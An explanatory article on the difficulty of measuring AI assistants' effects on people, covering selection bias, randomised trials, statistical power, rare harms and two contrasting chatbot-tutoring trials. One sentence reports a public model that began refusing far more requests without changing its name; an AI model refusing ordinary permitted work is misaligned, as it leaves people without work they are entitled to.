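# Why the real-world effects of AI assistants on people are hard to measure

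## What does it mean to say that an AI assistant had an effect on people?

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks when people ask them to in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). People use these programs for schoolwork and office work, and for help with medical worries and personal problems. Researchers know surprisingly little about whether using them makes people learn more, work better or feel less alone. Education researchers ran into most of the same difficulties in measuring effects during decades of testing tutoring schemes, textbooks and classroom software on large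 numbers of children.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years through its PISA programme. The 2025 round, whose results OECD (2026) announced in September, covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies and included new questions about AI chatbots. Students who said they never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments averaged 509 points in science, while those who used it for this every day or almost every day averaged 481. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) equated this 28-point gap, which already allows for socio-economic status, to roughly a year and a half of teaching. In *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that AI had led to a drop in scores. But Hong then quotes the OECD's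 caution that the relationships "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use on science performance".

A questionnaire can show that students who use AI score lower than students who don't, but it can't show that AI lowered their scores, because it can't collect what they would have scored without it.

### Four students and eight scores

An effect is the difference between what happened to people with the assistant and what would have happened to them without it. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. Each person *i* has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the assistant and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Here are both exam scores for four invented students at the end of a school year.

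| Student | Score with the assistant | Score without it | Effect | Chooses to use it? | Score on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 54 | 48 | +6 | Yes | 54 |
| Ben | 60 | 56 | +4 | Yes | 60 |
| Cleo | 70 | 72 | −2 | No | 72 |
| Dan | 84 | 84 | 0 | No | 84 |
| Average | 67 | 65 | +2 | | |

In real life, only the last column would be available. Ada either had the assistant this year or she didn't, so only one of her two scores exists. This means nobody can observe the assistant's effect on her, however good the data.

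Now compare users with non-users. Ada and Ben average 57, Cleo and Dan average 78, and the users are 21 points behind. Yet the assistant *raised* the users' scores, by 5 points on average. Without it they would have averaged 52 and been 26 points behind. The general rule is:

users' average − non-users' average = average effect on the users + the gap that would have existed anyway

In the example, −21 = 5 − 26. Statisticians call the gap that would have existed anyway selection bias, and they can reduce it by comparing students with similar measured characteristics. The PISA comparison adjusts for socio-economic status, but that doesn't account for students who rely on a chatbot because they are lost in science lessons.

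There are signs of something like this in the PISA results. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that when students use AI to help them learn in general, weekly users score about the same as non-users, while students who rarely use it score lower. Hong adds that those who use it almost daily also score lower. Harm that simply grew with use could not produce this pattern, because weekly users would then score lower than rare users.

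Comparing years instead of students is just as unreliable. Average science scores across OECD countries fell gradually between 2009 and 2022, then held steady from 2022 to 2025 as chatbots spread through schools, according to the OECD. Someone comparing years would conclude that AI halted the decline, while someone comparing users with non-users on the same science test would conclude that it set students back by a year and a half of learning.

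### What random assignment recovers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the assistant. Suppose a teacher draws two of the four names from a hat. There are six possible pairs, all equally likely, and the difference between the two groups' averages is −21, −8, −1, +5, +12 or +25, depending on the draw. Those six numbers average exactly +2, the true average effect. The draw that picks Ada and Ben is as misleading as their own choice was. But the teacher is just as likely to draw Cleo and Dan, and the errors cancel over all the draws because the chance of being picked doesn't depend on who is weak at science.

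A single random draw is close to worthless with four students, but with thousands, chance puts similar mixes of people in both groups. The results of those who go without the assistant are then a fair estimate of how the others would have done without it. The trial still measures only an average effect, which in the example hides the fact that Cleo did slightly worse with the assistant. It also relies on the assumption that one student's score doesn't depend on what another was given, which fails if Ada passes the chatbot's notes to Cleo.

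The effect of being offered an assistant differs from the effect of using it. Suppose a school offers one to 100 students chosen by lot, and 40 of them use it. If those 40 gain 5 points each and the other 60 gain nothing, the average gain over all 100 is 2 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered the assistant whether or not people then use it. Comparing only the 40 users with the comparison group would bring back selection bias, because those students chose to use the assistant. Dividing 2 by 0.4, the share of students who used it, does recover the users' 5-point gain, provided that the offer had no effect on the students who ignored it and that nobody in the comparison group used the assistant. The 2-point figure may well be more useful to a head teacher deciding whether to buy licences, since a school can offer a tool but can rarely make pupils use it.

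### How big, and how sure

A gain of 2 points on one school's exam is hard to interpret elsewhere, so researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies among people. If exam scores in the year group have an SD of 20 points, a 2-point gain is an effect size of 0.10 SD. PISA's designers originally set the SD across OECD countries at 100 points, so the gap between daily users and non-users is roughly 0.28 SD.

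Effects that large are uncommon in big trials. The education researchers Hugo Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis reanalysed 141 large randomised trials of school programmes, involving 1.2 million children and commissioned by one British and one American funder. The average difference between the groups was 0.06 SD. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means there is a 51.7% chance that a randomly chosen child who had the programme scores higher than a randomly chosen child who did not. If the programme had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

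If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the difference between two children, one chosen at random from each group, has a mean of 0.06 SD and a standard deviation of √2 SD. The chance that this difference is above zero is 51.7%, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 0.06/√2, or 0.042. On the exam with a 20-point spread, 0.06 SD is 1.2 points. The 51.7% doesn't measure how many children benefited, because every child may have gained 1.2 points, or one in ten may have gained 12 and the rest nothing.

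Any such figure depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with a study's data, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 studies out of 100. If a trial with 200 students in each group finds an effect of 0.06 SD, its interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.26 SD, so the data are compatible with a modest harm, no effect, or a gain four times the average in those 141 trials. With 10,000 students in each group, the interval would narrow to between about 0.03 and 0.09 SD.

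### Three ways for a study to miss

A narrow interval around an estimated effect shows only that chance error is small. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials, nearly all randomised, of how language models affect human performance. They grouped the problems these researchers described by the type of validity each one threatened.

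Construct validity is how well the things a study sets up and measures match what it is meant to study. One interviewee brought up the trials of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, so a comparison group working in a bare text editor would show the gain over a way of working that nobody used. The outcome a study measures can also be a poor match. For example, a homework mark earned with a chatbot open is at best a proxy outcome for learning, which is something quick to measure that stands in for what matters.

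Internal validity is the extent to which the difference between the groups is the effect of the assistant on the people in the study. The obvious threat with AI is contamination, where members of the comparison group use a chatbot anyway, since anyone with a browser can find one. In a drug trial, as one of the interviewees remarked, patients who don't get the drug can seldom find it elsewhere.

External validity is how well a result holds for other people, places, times and versions of the tool. A researcher studying AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. The trial's result may have been sound for law students and still a poor guide to law firms. Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. Paskov and colleagues write that short, tightly controlled studies usually keep the comparison groups separate but look little like everyday use,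 while long studies in real workplaces make it harder to keep the groups separate.

### Capability, usage and effect

Most of what the public hears about AI assistants comes from benchmarks and usage data. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure what a model can do by itself, while usage data record what people do with it. Neither shows what would have happened to the same people without the assistant, so neither measures its effect on them.

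*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic and purpose, so no researcher read the messages. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and computer programming accounted for 4.2%. A newer analysis, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), covers 250,000 conversations and examines how critical the delegated tasks are.

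The value ChatGPT adds is whatever it gives people beyond what they would have got without it, perhaps from a search engine, a colleague or a textbook. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* concluded from the 2025 study that the product was "creating real economic value". Continued use is some evidence for this, since people who keep coming back presumably find ChatGPT worth their while. But the logs don't show what those people would have got otherwise, so they can't establish how much value ChatGPT added.

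A model's capability can be an even worse guide to its effect on people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same tasks. Doctors wrote ten scenarios of someone falling ill at home. Given the full text, three language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The study then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to work through scenarios either with one of those models or with whatever they would normally use, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The comparison group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not clearly differ in how often they chose the right next step, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

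In conversation with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left things out. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message gave only some of the symptoms. Even when a model suggested the right condition, many users left it out of their answer. That is perhaps less surprising given that the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of them were correct. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while people using it scored below 20%.

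The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the participants were reading about an illness instead of having one. The figures may well be different for current assistants and real patients. The trial still shows that users don't necessarily benefit from a model that can answer correctly, which only a trial with human participants could have shown.

### Why look to education

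An AI assistant is much more like a textbook, which does nothing until somebody reads it, than a drug, which works whether or not the patient is paying attention. Schools in OECD countries went from six computers for every ten students in 2012 to nine in 2025, and the OECD finds no association, on average, between the number of computers per student and science scores. This finding is correlational, with all the weaknesses described above, but it is consistent with the gain of 0.06 SD that programmes achieved in the randomised trials.

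Education also resembles AI use in that the important benefits arrive late, and same-day judgments are an unreliable guide to them. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They compared these ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned over the year. Models whose ratings agreed more with the observers' did not agree more with the learning gains, and in many cases agreed less.

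Schools differ, as do workplaces and households, so an average across them may not describe any of them well. The Star reports that almost 40% of students in Japan say they never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, compared with 4% in Vietnam. Among students who use AI daily, those who are regularly asked in class to assess AI-generated information score 13 points higher in science than other daily users.

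The parallel has limits, some of which favour the AI researcher. Software can be copied exactly, whereas a tutoring scheme changes with every teacher who delivers it. Conversations with the same software still vary, however. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two participants described the same bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Developers can also use logs to see who took up an offer and what they did with it, while a school researcher depends on observers and questionnaires.

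The third difference is that AI products change within months, often without notice, whereas a reading scheme can stay much the same for the length of a five-year trial. Even a three-month trial of an AI product can end with a different product from the one it began with. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a cybersecurity study when they saw a publicly available model start refusing far more requests, although its name had not changed.

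## Why do large, careful trials often fail to give a clear answer?

Random assignment removes selection bias but leaves chance error, and in education trials the chance error is usually larger than the effect the researchers are looking for. The 141 school trials described above are the best record of how often this happens. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) took 82 of them from the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England and 59 from the National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance (NCEE) in the United States. Both funders make researchers register their measures and analyses in advance, bring in independent evaluators, and publish every result. They test only programmes they consider promising, and the EEF spends about £500,000 on each trial.

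The median trial had 2,386 students. Even so, the average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, five times the average effect of 0.06 SD. A trial with exactly those figures would have an interval from −0.09 SD, a mild harm, to 0.21 SD, nearly as much as American pupils of about 11 gain on a standardised reading test in a year (0.23 SD). Only 23% of the trials had an interval entirely above zero, and 3% had one entirely below.

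### Works, does not work, cannot tell

A non-significant result may mean that the trial was precise enough to show that the programme does little, or that it was too imprecise to show whether the programme works. To tell these cases apart, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which is the probability of the data if the programme works divided by their probability if it has no effect.

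For this calculation, they took "works" to mean an effect between zero and roughly 0.4 SD, with small effects more likely than large ones (half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2). A Bayes factor above 3 counts as evidence that the programme works, and one below 1/3 as evidence that it doesn't. Anything in between is uninformative, because neither possibility explains the data much better than the other. Here is how the method sorts three invented trials, each with an interval 0.24 SD wide, the median width in the 141 trials.

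| Effect found (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Bayes factor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 | 9 | Works |
| 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 | 0.75 | Cannot tell |
| 0 | −0.12 to 0.12 | 0.29 | Does not work |

Of the real trials, 23% supported the programme, 38% supported no effect and 40% were uninformative (figures are rounded). Whether a trial is informative depends on its precision as much as on the size of the effect. If the interval around the zero result were 0.30 SD wide instead of 0.24, its Bayes factor would be 0.36, and even a finding of exactly no difference would be uninformative.

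"Does not work" is also a weaker verdict than it sounds, because the interval around zero in the table still includes 0.06 SD, the average effect of all these programmes. Such a trial shows that the effects people hoped for are unlikely, but it can't rule out a small effect, which may well matter for a cheap product that a billion people use.

### Poor programmes or weak trials?

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis offer three possible explanations and don't choose between them. The research behind the programmes may be unreliable, since only 0.13% of articles in leading education journals report an attempt to replicate an earlier finding. The research may be good, but the programmes based on it were poorly designed or schools carried them out badly. Or the programmes may work, but the trials were too weak to detect the effect. For example, one EEF trial offered pupils financial incentives to improve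 their motivation, then measured their results in a national exam. Exam results matter more than answers to a motivation questionnaire, but so many other things affect them that any effect of the incentives would be hard to see.

In a reply titled *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, Camilla Nevill, the EEF's head of evaluation, shares the worries about earlier research and implementation but rejects the label "uninformative". Lortie-Forgues and Inglis had applied it to 57% of the trials, then corrected the figure to 40%. EEF trials usually compare a programme with whatever schools already do, so finding no difference could mean that both worked equally well. The trials also collect data on costs, how faithfully schools followed the programme, and other outcomes. Nevill calculates that a trial would need more than 800 schools to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, and an effect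 that small might not justify an expensive programme anyway. Nevill would rather test several versions of an idea on a smaller scale and combine the results.

Nevill is right that a trial can teach schools something without settling whether the programme raised attainment. But a head teacher deciding whether to pay for the programme mostly needs to know whether it raises attainment. Nevill wrote that EEF trials had grown steadily in size, yet Sims, Anders and colleagues, including Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, found no appreciable gain in precision across 119 EEF trials published up to 2025 (*Experimental education research*). In one of their examples, a trial of the Embedding Formative Assessment programme found a gain of 0.10 SD, well above average, but the interval still ran from −0.01 to 0.21.

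Sims and colleagues conclude that trials of this kind are a poor way to choose between programmes. At the usual precision of these trials, a middling result is statistically indistinguishable from results anywhere between the 10th and the 70th percentile. They recommend first running cheaper experiments that test one step in how a programme is meant to work. For instance, two trials tested a handwriting scheme that was supposed to improve children's writing by making their handwriting faster. Neither their writing nor their speed improved, and a small experiment could have shown much sooner that the scheme didn't increase speed.

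### How many people a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. If a trial has *n* people in each of two groups and measures the outcome in standard deviations, each group's average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n), called its standard error.

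A result is significant at the conventional 5% level if the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many repetitions of the trial, the estimates would form a bell curve around the true effect. To have 80% power, the trial needs 80% of that curve to lie beyond the 1.96 mark, which happens when the true effect is another 0.84 standard errors further out. So the true effect *d* must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

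d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so halving the effect quadruples the number. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs about 390 people per group if the effect is 0.20 SD, 1,570 if it is 0.10 SD and 4,360 if it is 0.06 SD. The 141 school trials had, on average, a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, and only nine of them had at least an 80% chance.

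These numbers assume that chance assigns each person separately. Schools often can't work that way, because pupils with a chatbot would share it with the classmates next to them, so researchers assign whole classes or whole schools. Pupils in the same class have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, which makes their scores resemble one another. The 25th pupil in a class therefore adds much less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

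1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of pupils per class and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.15, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. A class of 25 is then worth about as much as five and a half unrelated pupils. Testing bigger classes barely helps, since at this value of ρ no class, however large, is worth more than 1/0.15, or about seven. The trial needs more classes, which means more teachers to recruit and train. An employer who gives an assistant to whole teams at once faces the same arithmetic.

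Researchers can recover part of the lost precision by testing pupils before the trial. Pupils who did well last year mostly do well this year, so much of the spread in final scores has nothing to do with the programme. Researchers can therefore compare each final score with the one predicted from the earlier test. If the earlier test accounts for half of the variation in final scores, both between classes and within them, the trial needs half as many pupils.

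| True effect (SD) | People per group, assigned one by one | Assigned in classes of 25 (ρ = 0.15) | In classes, with a baseline test that explains half the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | 20,100 | 10,000 |

Nevill's figure of 800 schools comes from the same reasoning, with ρ = 0.1 and half of the variation explained. If each school tests 25 pupils, the formulas give about 850 schools to detect an effect of 0.05 SD.

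### Most AI trials are far smaller

Studies of AI assistants rarely have samples anywhere near this large. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) combines studies of generative AI in mathematics learning and is updated every two months. Its November 2026 version includes 37 studies, of which only 12 randomly assigned individuals and another eight randomly assigned whole groups. The 37 studies have 6,061 participants in total, or about 164 each. With 82 people in each of two groups, the smallest effect a study can detect with 80% power is 0.44 SD, seven times the average effect in the school trials. Mental health studies are similarly small. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, another review, covers 11 studies with 2,220 participants, about 200 each.

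A small trial can still rule out a large effect. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial of whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for programmers to maintain. The second phase had 75 participants, enough by the rule above to detect an effect of about 0.65 SD. It found no significant differences, which the researchers describe as evidence against large effects but not against small or moderate ones.

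Pooling small studies narrows the interval, but sometimes not enough to give a clear answer. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with a total of 1,069 participants. The combined effect on exam performance was 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The low end would mean that AI assistance does slightly more damage than the worst result in the 141 school trials, and the high end would mean that it helps nearly eight times as much as their average programme. The interval is this wide partly because the samples were small and partly because the ten studies' results differed by much more than chance would explain.

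The mathematics studies give a much clearer answer. Their pooled effect is 0.52 SD (95% interval 0.32 to 0.72), and Strohmaier and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results over unfavourable ones. If the effect were as large in ordinary schools, chatbots would be almost nine times as effective as the average programme in the EEF and NCEE trials. Short studies with tests close to what was taught tend to find larger effects, which probably explains part of the gap. The small size of the studies could also have inflated the result.

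### Why significant results exaggerate

If a programme's true effect is 0.06 SD and its trials have confidence intervals 0.30 SD wide, the average for the two funders, an estimate must reach 0.15 SD to be significant, which is two and a half times the true effect. About one trial in eight will reach that threshold by luck, and the estimates from those trials will average about 0.19 SD. The full set of trials is still unbiased, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel, but looking only at the significant results introduces bias. This bias is much smaller in trials with 80% power, where significant results overstate the effect by about an eighth.

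In *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022), Sims, Anders, Inglis and Lortie-Forgues estimated the size of this bias in 22 EEF trials that the foundation had judged promising. The size depends on the programmes' true effects, which are unknown, so they used three sources of plausible values. The first was earlier studies of similar programmes, which they could find for only eight of the 22 trials. Based on those studies, the promising trials exaggerated the effect by a factor of 1.52 on average. The factor was 3.08 with typical effects from a review of 750 education trials, and 5.55 with average effects from the NCEE's trials. They consider the NCEE figures arguably the most reasonable, since that funder publishes everything. The chance that a programme judged promising was harmful ranged from 1% to 16%.

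A second, larger trial would tend to find a smaller effect than the first even if every school ran the programme perfectly, because the first estimate was too high. Researchers in education usually blame the drop on the difficulty of running a programme well in many schools, which is real but only part of the explanation.

Exaggerated results also lead researchers to make later studies too small. A researcher who believes the 0.19 SD from the example will recruit about 435 people per group, expecting 80% power. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, the new trial has only about 14% power, and a significant result would exaggerate the effect again. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this cycle of unrealistic optimism and disappointment in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?* (2023), and points out that observational studies have the same bias when researchers select their significant results.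 Switching from trials to large datasets therefore doesn't fix selective reporting.

Some AI researchers want a stricter standard of proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance threshold for novel causal claims at 0.5% instead of 5%. This would greatly reduce false alarms, but it raises the sample-size rule to 26.6 / d², so a trial needs about 70% more people to keep the same power. If trials stay at their current size, the stricter threshold will make the exaggeration worse, because only the estimates most inflated by chance will pass. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and relying less on a yes-or-no test. This gives readers more information and requires no extra participants.

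### Harms too rare for a trial to see

Everyone who sits a test adds some information about the average score. When the outcome is a rare harm, almost everyone in the trial contributes a zero. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would suffer a psychotic episode, a loss of contact with reality, over some period without an assistant, and that using one doubles the rate to two in 10,000. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two rates, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

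n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

where 7.85 is the square of the 2.80 in the earlier rule, before rounding. A trial that size would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other, so 470,000 people would have to take part for the sake of roughly 70 cases.

A small trial that finds no cases of a harm offers little reassurance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a rule for this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a harm affects a share *p* of people, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero cases among n people is therefore still compatible with a rate as high as 3/n, provided n is above 30. If 200 people use a chatbot in a trial and none has a crisis, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15 million people out of a billion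 users. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 users without a case.

AI companies do observe enough people to see rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures are alarming and justify building safeguards, but like other usage data, they don't show how many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. A company couldn't learn this by recording more conversations.

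Larger trials don't reduce detection errors either. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 of a million users are in crisis, and software catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, it flags about 1,100 people, and only 99 of those flags are correct. If a new model's writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the software would flag about 100 more people, roughly the same increase as if the number of real crises had doubled.

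*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) had similar limits, despite covering 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that weren't really their own. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The sample was large enough to make chance error in that figure negligible. But privacy restrictions meant the researchers could only study single transcripts, so they mostly rated the potential for harm and couldn't follow what users later believed or did.

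In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common over time, particularly after May 2025, around the time two new Claude models were released. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the models, because the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Random assignment could separate these explanations. In a deactivation experiment, for example, researchers randomly choose some existing users to stop using the product for a time. For harms as rare as one in 10,000, though, such an experiment would need hundreds of thousands of people, and researchers would have to find out what happened to them after they closed the app.

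## Why does the same kind of assistant help in one setting and harm in another?

A trial can measure an average effect precisely and still be a poor guide to the effect in another school or office, because the average depends on the people and places in the trial. In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach urged colleagues to find out which teaching methods suit which learners. By 1975 he thought this was not enough, because studies of the same method kept finding different patterns. How a method's effect depended on the learner also varied with the teacher, the subject and the school. For instance, a pupil who likes to work things out alone may do well with a teacher who gives few instructions, but perhaps only in mathematics and only in a quiet class. Statisticians call such dependences interactions, and Cronbach compared searching for them to entering a hall of mirrors. He also warned that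 generalisations decay, so a finding that describes one decade well may be only of historical interest in the next.

In *Educational Research* (2002), the education professor David Berliner argued that education is harder to study than physics because physicists more often find the same regularities wherever they look. In the American Follow Through study, schools in many places tried more than a dozen models of early education, and pupils' achievement varied more within each model than between models.

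Berliner's other main example is a study of 93 classrooms that compared pupils' test anxiety with their achievement. On average, more anxious pupils did somewhat worse. But the correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, ranged from about −0.80 in some classes to 0.45 in another. Berliner concluded that there were 93 different patterns, which overstates the variation. If every class had 25 pupils and the same true correlation of −0.25, chance alone would typically spread the 93 results from about −0.66 to 0.27. The observed range is wider, so the classes probably did differ, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

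Berliner also gives an example of sound research going out of date. Studies from the 1960s on what motivates women to achieve were useless by the 1970s because feminism had changed women's lives. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that the internet's growing role in social life has made this kind of decay a potentially large source of error.

Berliner wanted the American government to fund case studies and other methods as well as randomised trials. A case study can suggest why a programme worked in one school and failed in another. But it is hard to tell from case studies whether the programme's effect differed between the schools or only the selection bias did, so researchers still need trials in more than one place.

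### A loss in Maryland and a gain in Nigeria

Two randomised trials of similar chatbots reached opposite results. The University of Maryland had developed a study assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its provost wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested it in autumn 2025 with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, 2026). They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant drew its answers from materials the instructor had selected.

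Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the assistant. Recorded participation (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes on the course website) was 0.90 SD lower. Students in those sections were also active on the site on fewer days (−0.51 SD), and their homework scores were no better or slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other ways of studying. A student loses nothing by asking a chatbot when an essay is due instead of looking it up, but one who stops taking quizzes or asking the instructor questions may lose practice they would have learned from. In a survey, users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructor fewer questions. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that about 74% of students'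 requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

The difficulty with this account is that few students used the assistant. Palmer (2026) reported in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only 15% of the students who had access ever tried it. If take-up was about the same in the sections behind the main result, and the offer did not affect students who ignored it, we can estimate the effect per user by dividing the effect of the offer by the share who used it. This gives −0.37/0.15, or a loss of about 2.5 SD, enough to move a middling student into the bottom 1% of the class. For participation, the same calculation gives an implausibly large 6 SD.

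The education researcher Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, raises a similar objection and adds that about 40% of the students who tried the assistant used it in only one session. If the effects are real, most of them must have come from something other than students using the tool. Perhaps instructors who had the assistant taught differently, or students took an official chatbot as permission to use ChatGPT. Either would be an effect of introducing the assistant, but not of being tutored by it.

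Chance may also explain much of the result, because the trial randomised 30 instructors, each teaching about 79 students, rather than the 2,379 students individually. If differences between instructors accounted for 15% of the variation in grades, the sample would be equivalent to about 190 unrelated students by the clustering formula from the previous section, and the trial would have 80% power only for effects of at least 0.41 SD. Comparing sections of the same course removes some irrelevant variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

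Instructors also usually decide the grades and the number of online quizzes. The trial had so few instructors that a couple of strict markers in one group could noticeably lower its average, however many students they taught. Across all the courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD in one version of the paper, with a p-value reported only as below 0.10. The Maryland trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and better evidence that offering students a chatbot does not get them to study with it. In October 2026, the university was still holding off on a wider release.

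The Nigerian trial differed from this in almost every respect. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank programme at nine state schools in Benin City. Over six weeks in mid-2024, students of about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, on topics from their English course. A teacher gave them an opening prompt, designed to make the chatbot tutor them rather than just give them answers, then walked around keeping them on task. The researchers chose participants at random from student volunteers, and the other volunteers continued with their ordinary lessons.

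Students who won a place scored 0.31 SD higher on the programme's final test, which covered English, AI and computers. On the English questions alone, the gain was 0.24 SD. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own end-of-term English exam, which covered much more than the twelve sessions had.

This trial has problems too. About 36% of the students who won a place and 50% of the comparison group never took the final test, so the two sets of test-takers may have differed in more than whether they won a place. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing, and it stayed positive. Leaving out the largest school, which supplied a third of the students, halved the estimated effect to 0.16 SD. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot and up to 18 extra hours of supervised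 English. Students might have made much of the same gain by spending those hours with a textbook.

### Many differences, few trials

| | Maryland | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Undergraduates in a range of subjects | School students who volunteered for extra English |
| Supervision | None while using the assistant | A teacher in the room |
| Other study | The assistant could take its place | The sessions came on top of it |
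| How the chatbot replied | Direct answers by default; only two instructors ended the term in tutor mode | Prompts asked it to act as a tutor |
| Use | 15% of students tried it | Average attendance of 72% |
| Outcome | Final course grade | A test written for the programme, and a school exam |
| Effect of the offer | −0.37 SD | +0.31 SD |

The two models are close relatives, so they are an unlikely explanation for the gap. Any of the other differences could be responsible. Suppose each of the six contributes a fixed amount, *c₁* to *c₆*, to the gap between the two effects:

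c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ + c₆ = 0.31 − (−0.37) = 0.68

The two trials differ in six features, so explaining the 0.68 SD gap between their results is like solving one equation with six unknowns. Supervision might account for the whole gap, or each feature might account for about 0.11 SD. Supervision might also account for 1 SD, with the choice of test offsetting part of it. Another trial would add only one more equation. If the features interact, as Cronbach found they do, each feature's contribution depends on the others. Six features with two possible forms each make 64 possible settings, and the trials cover two of them.

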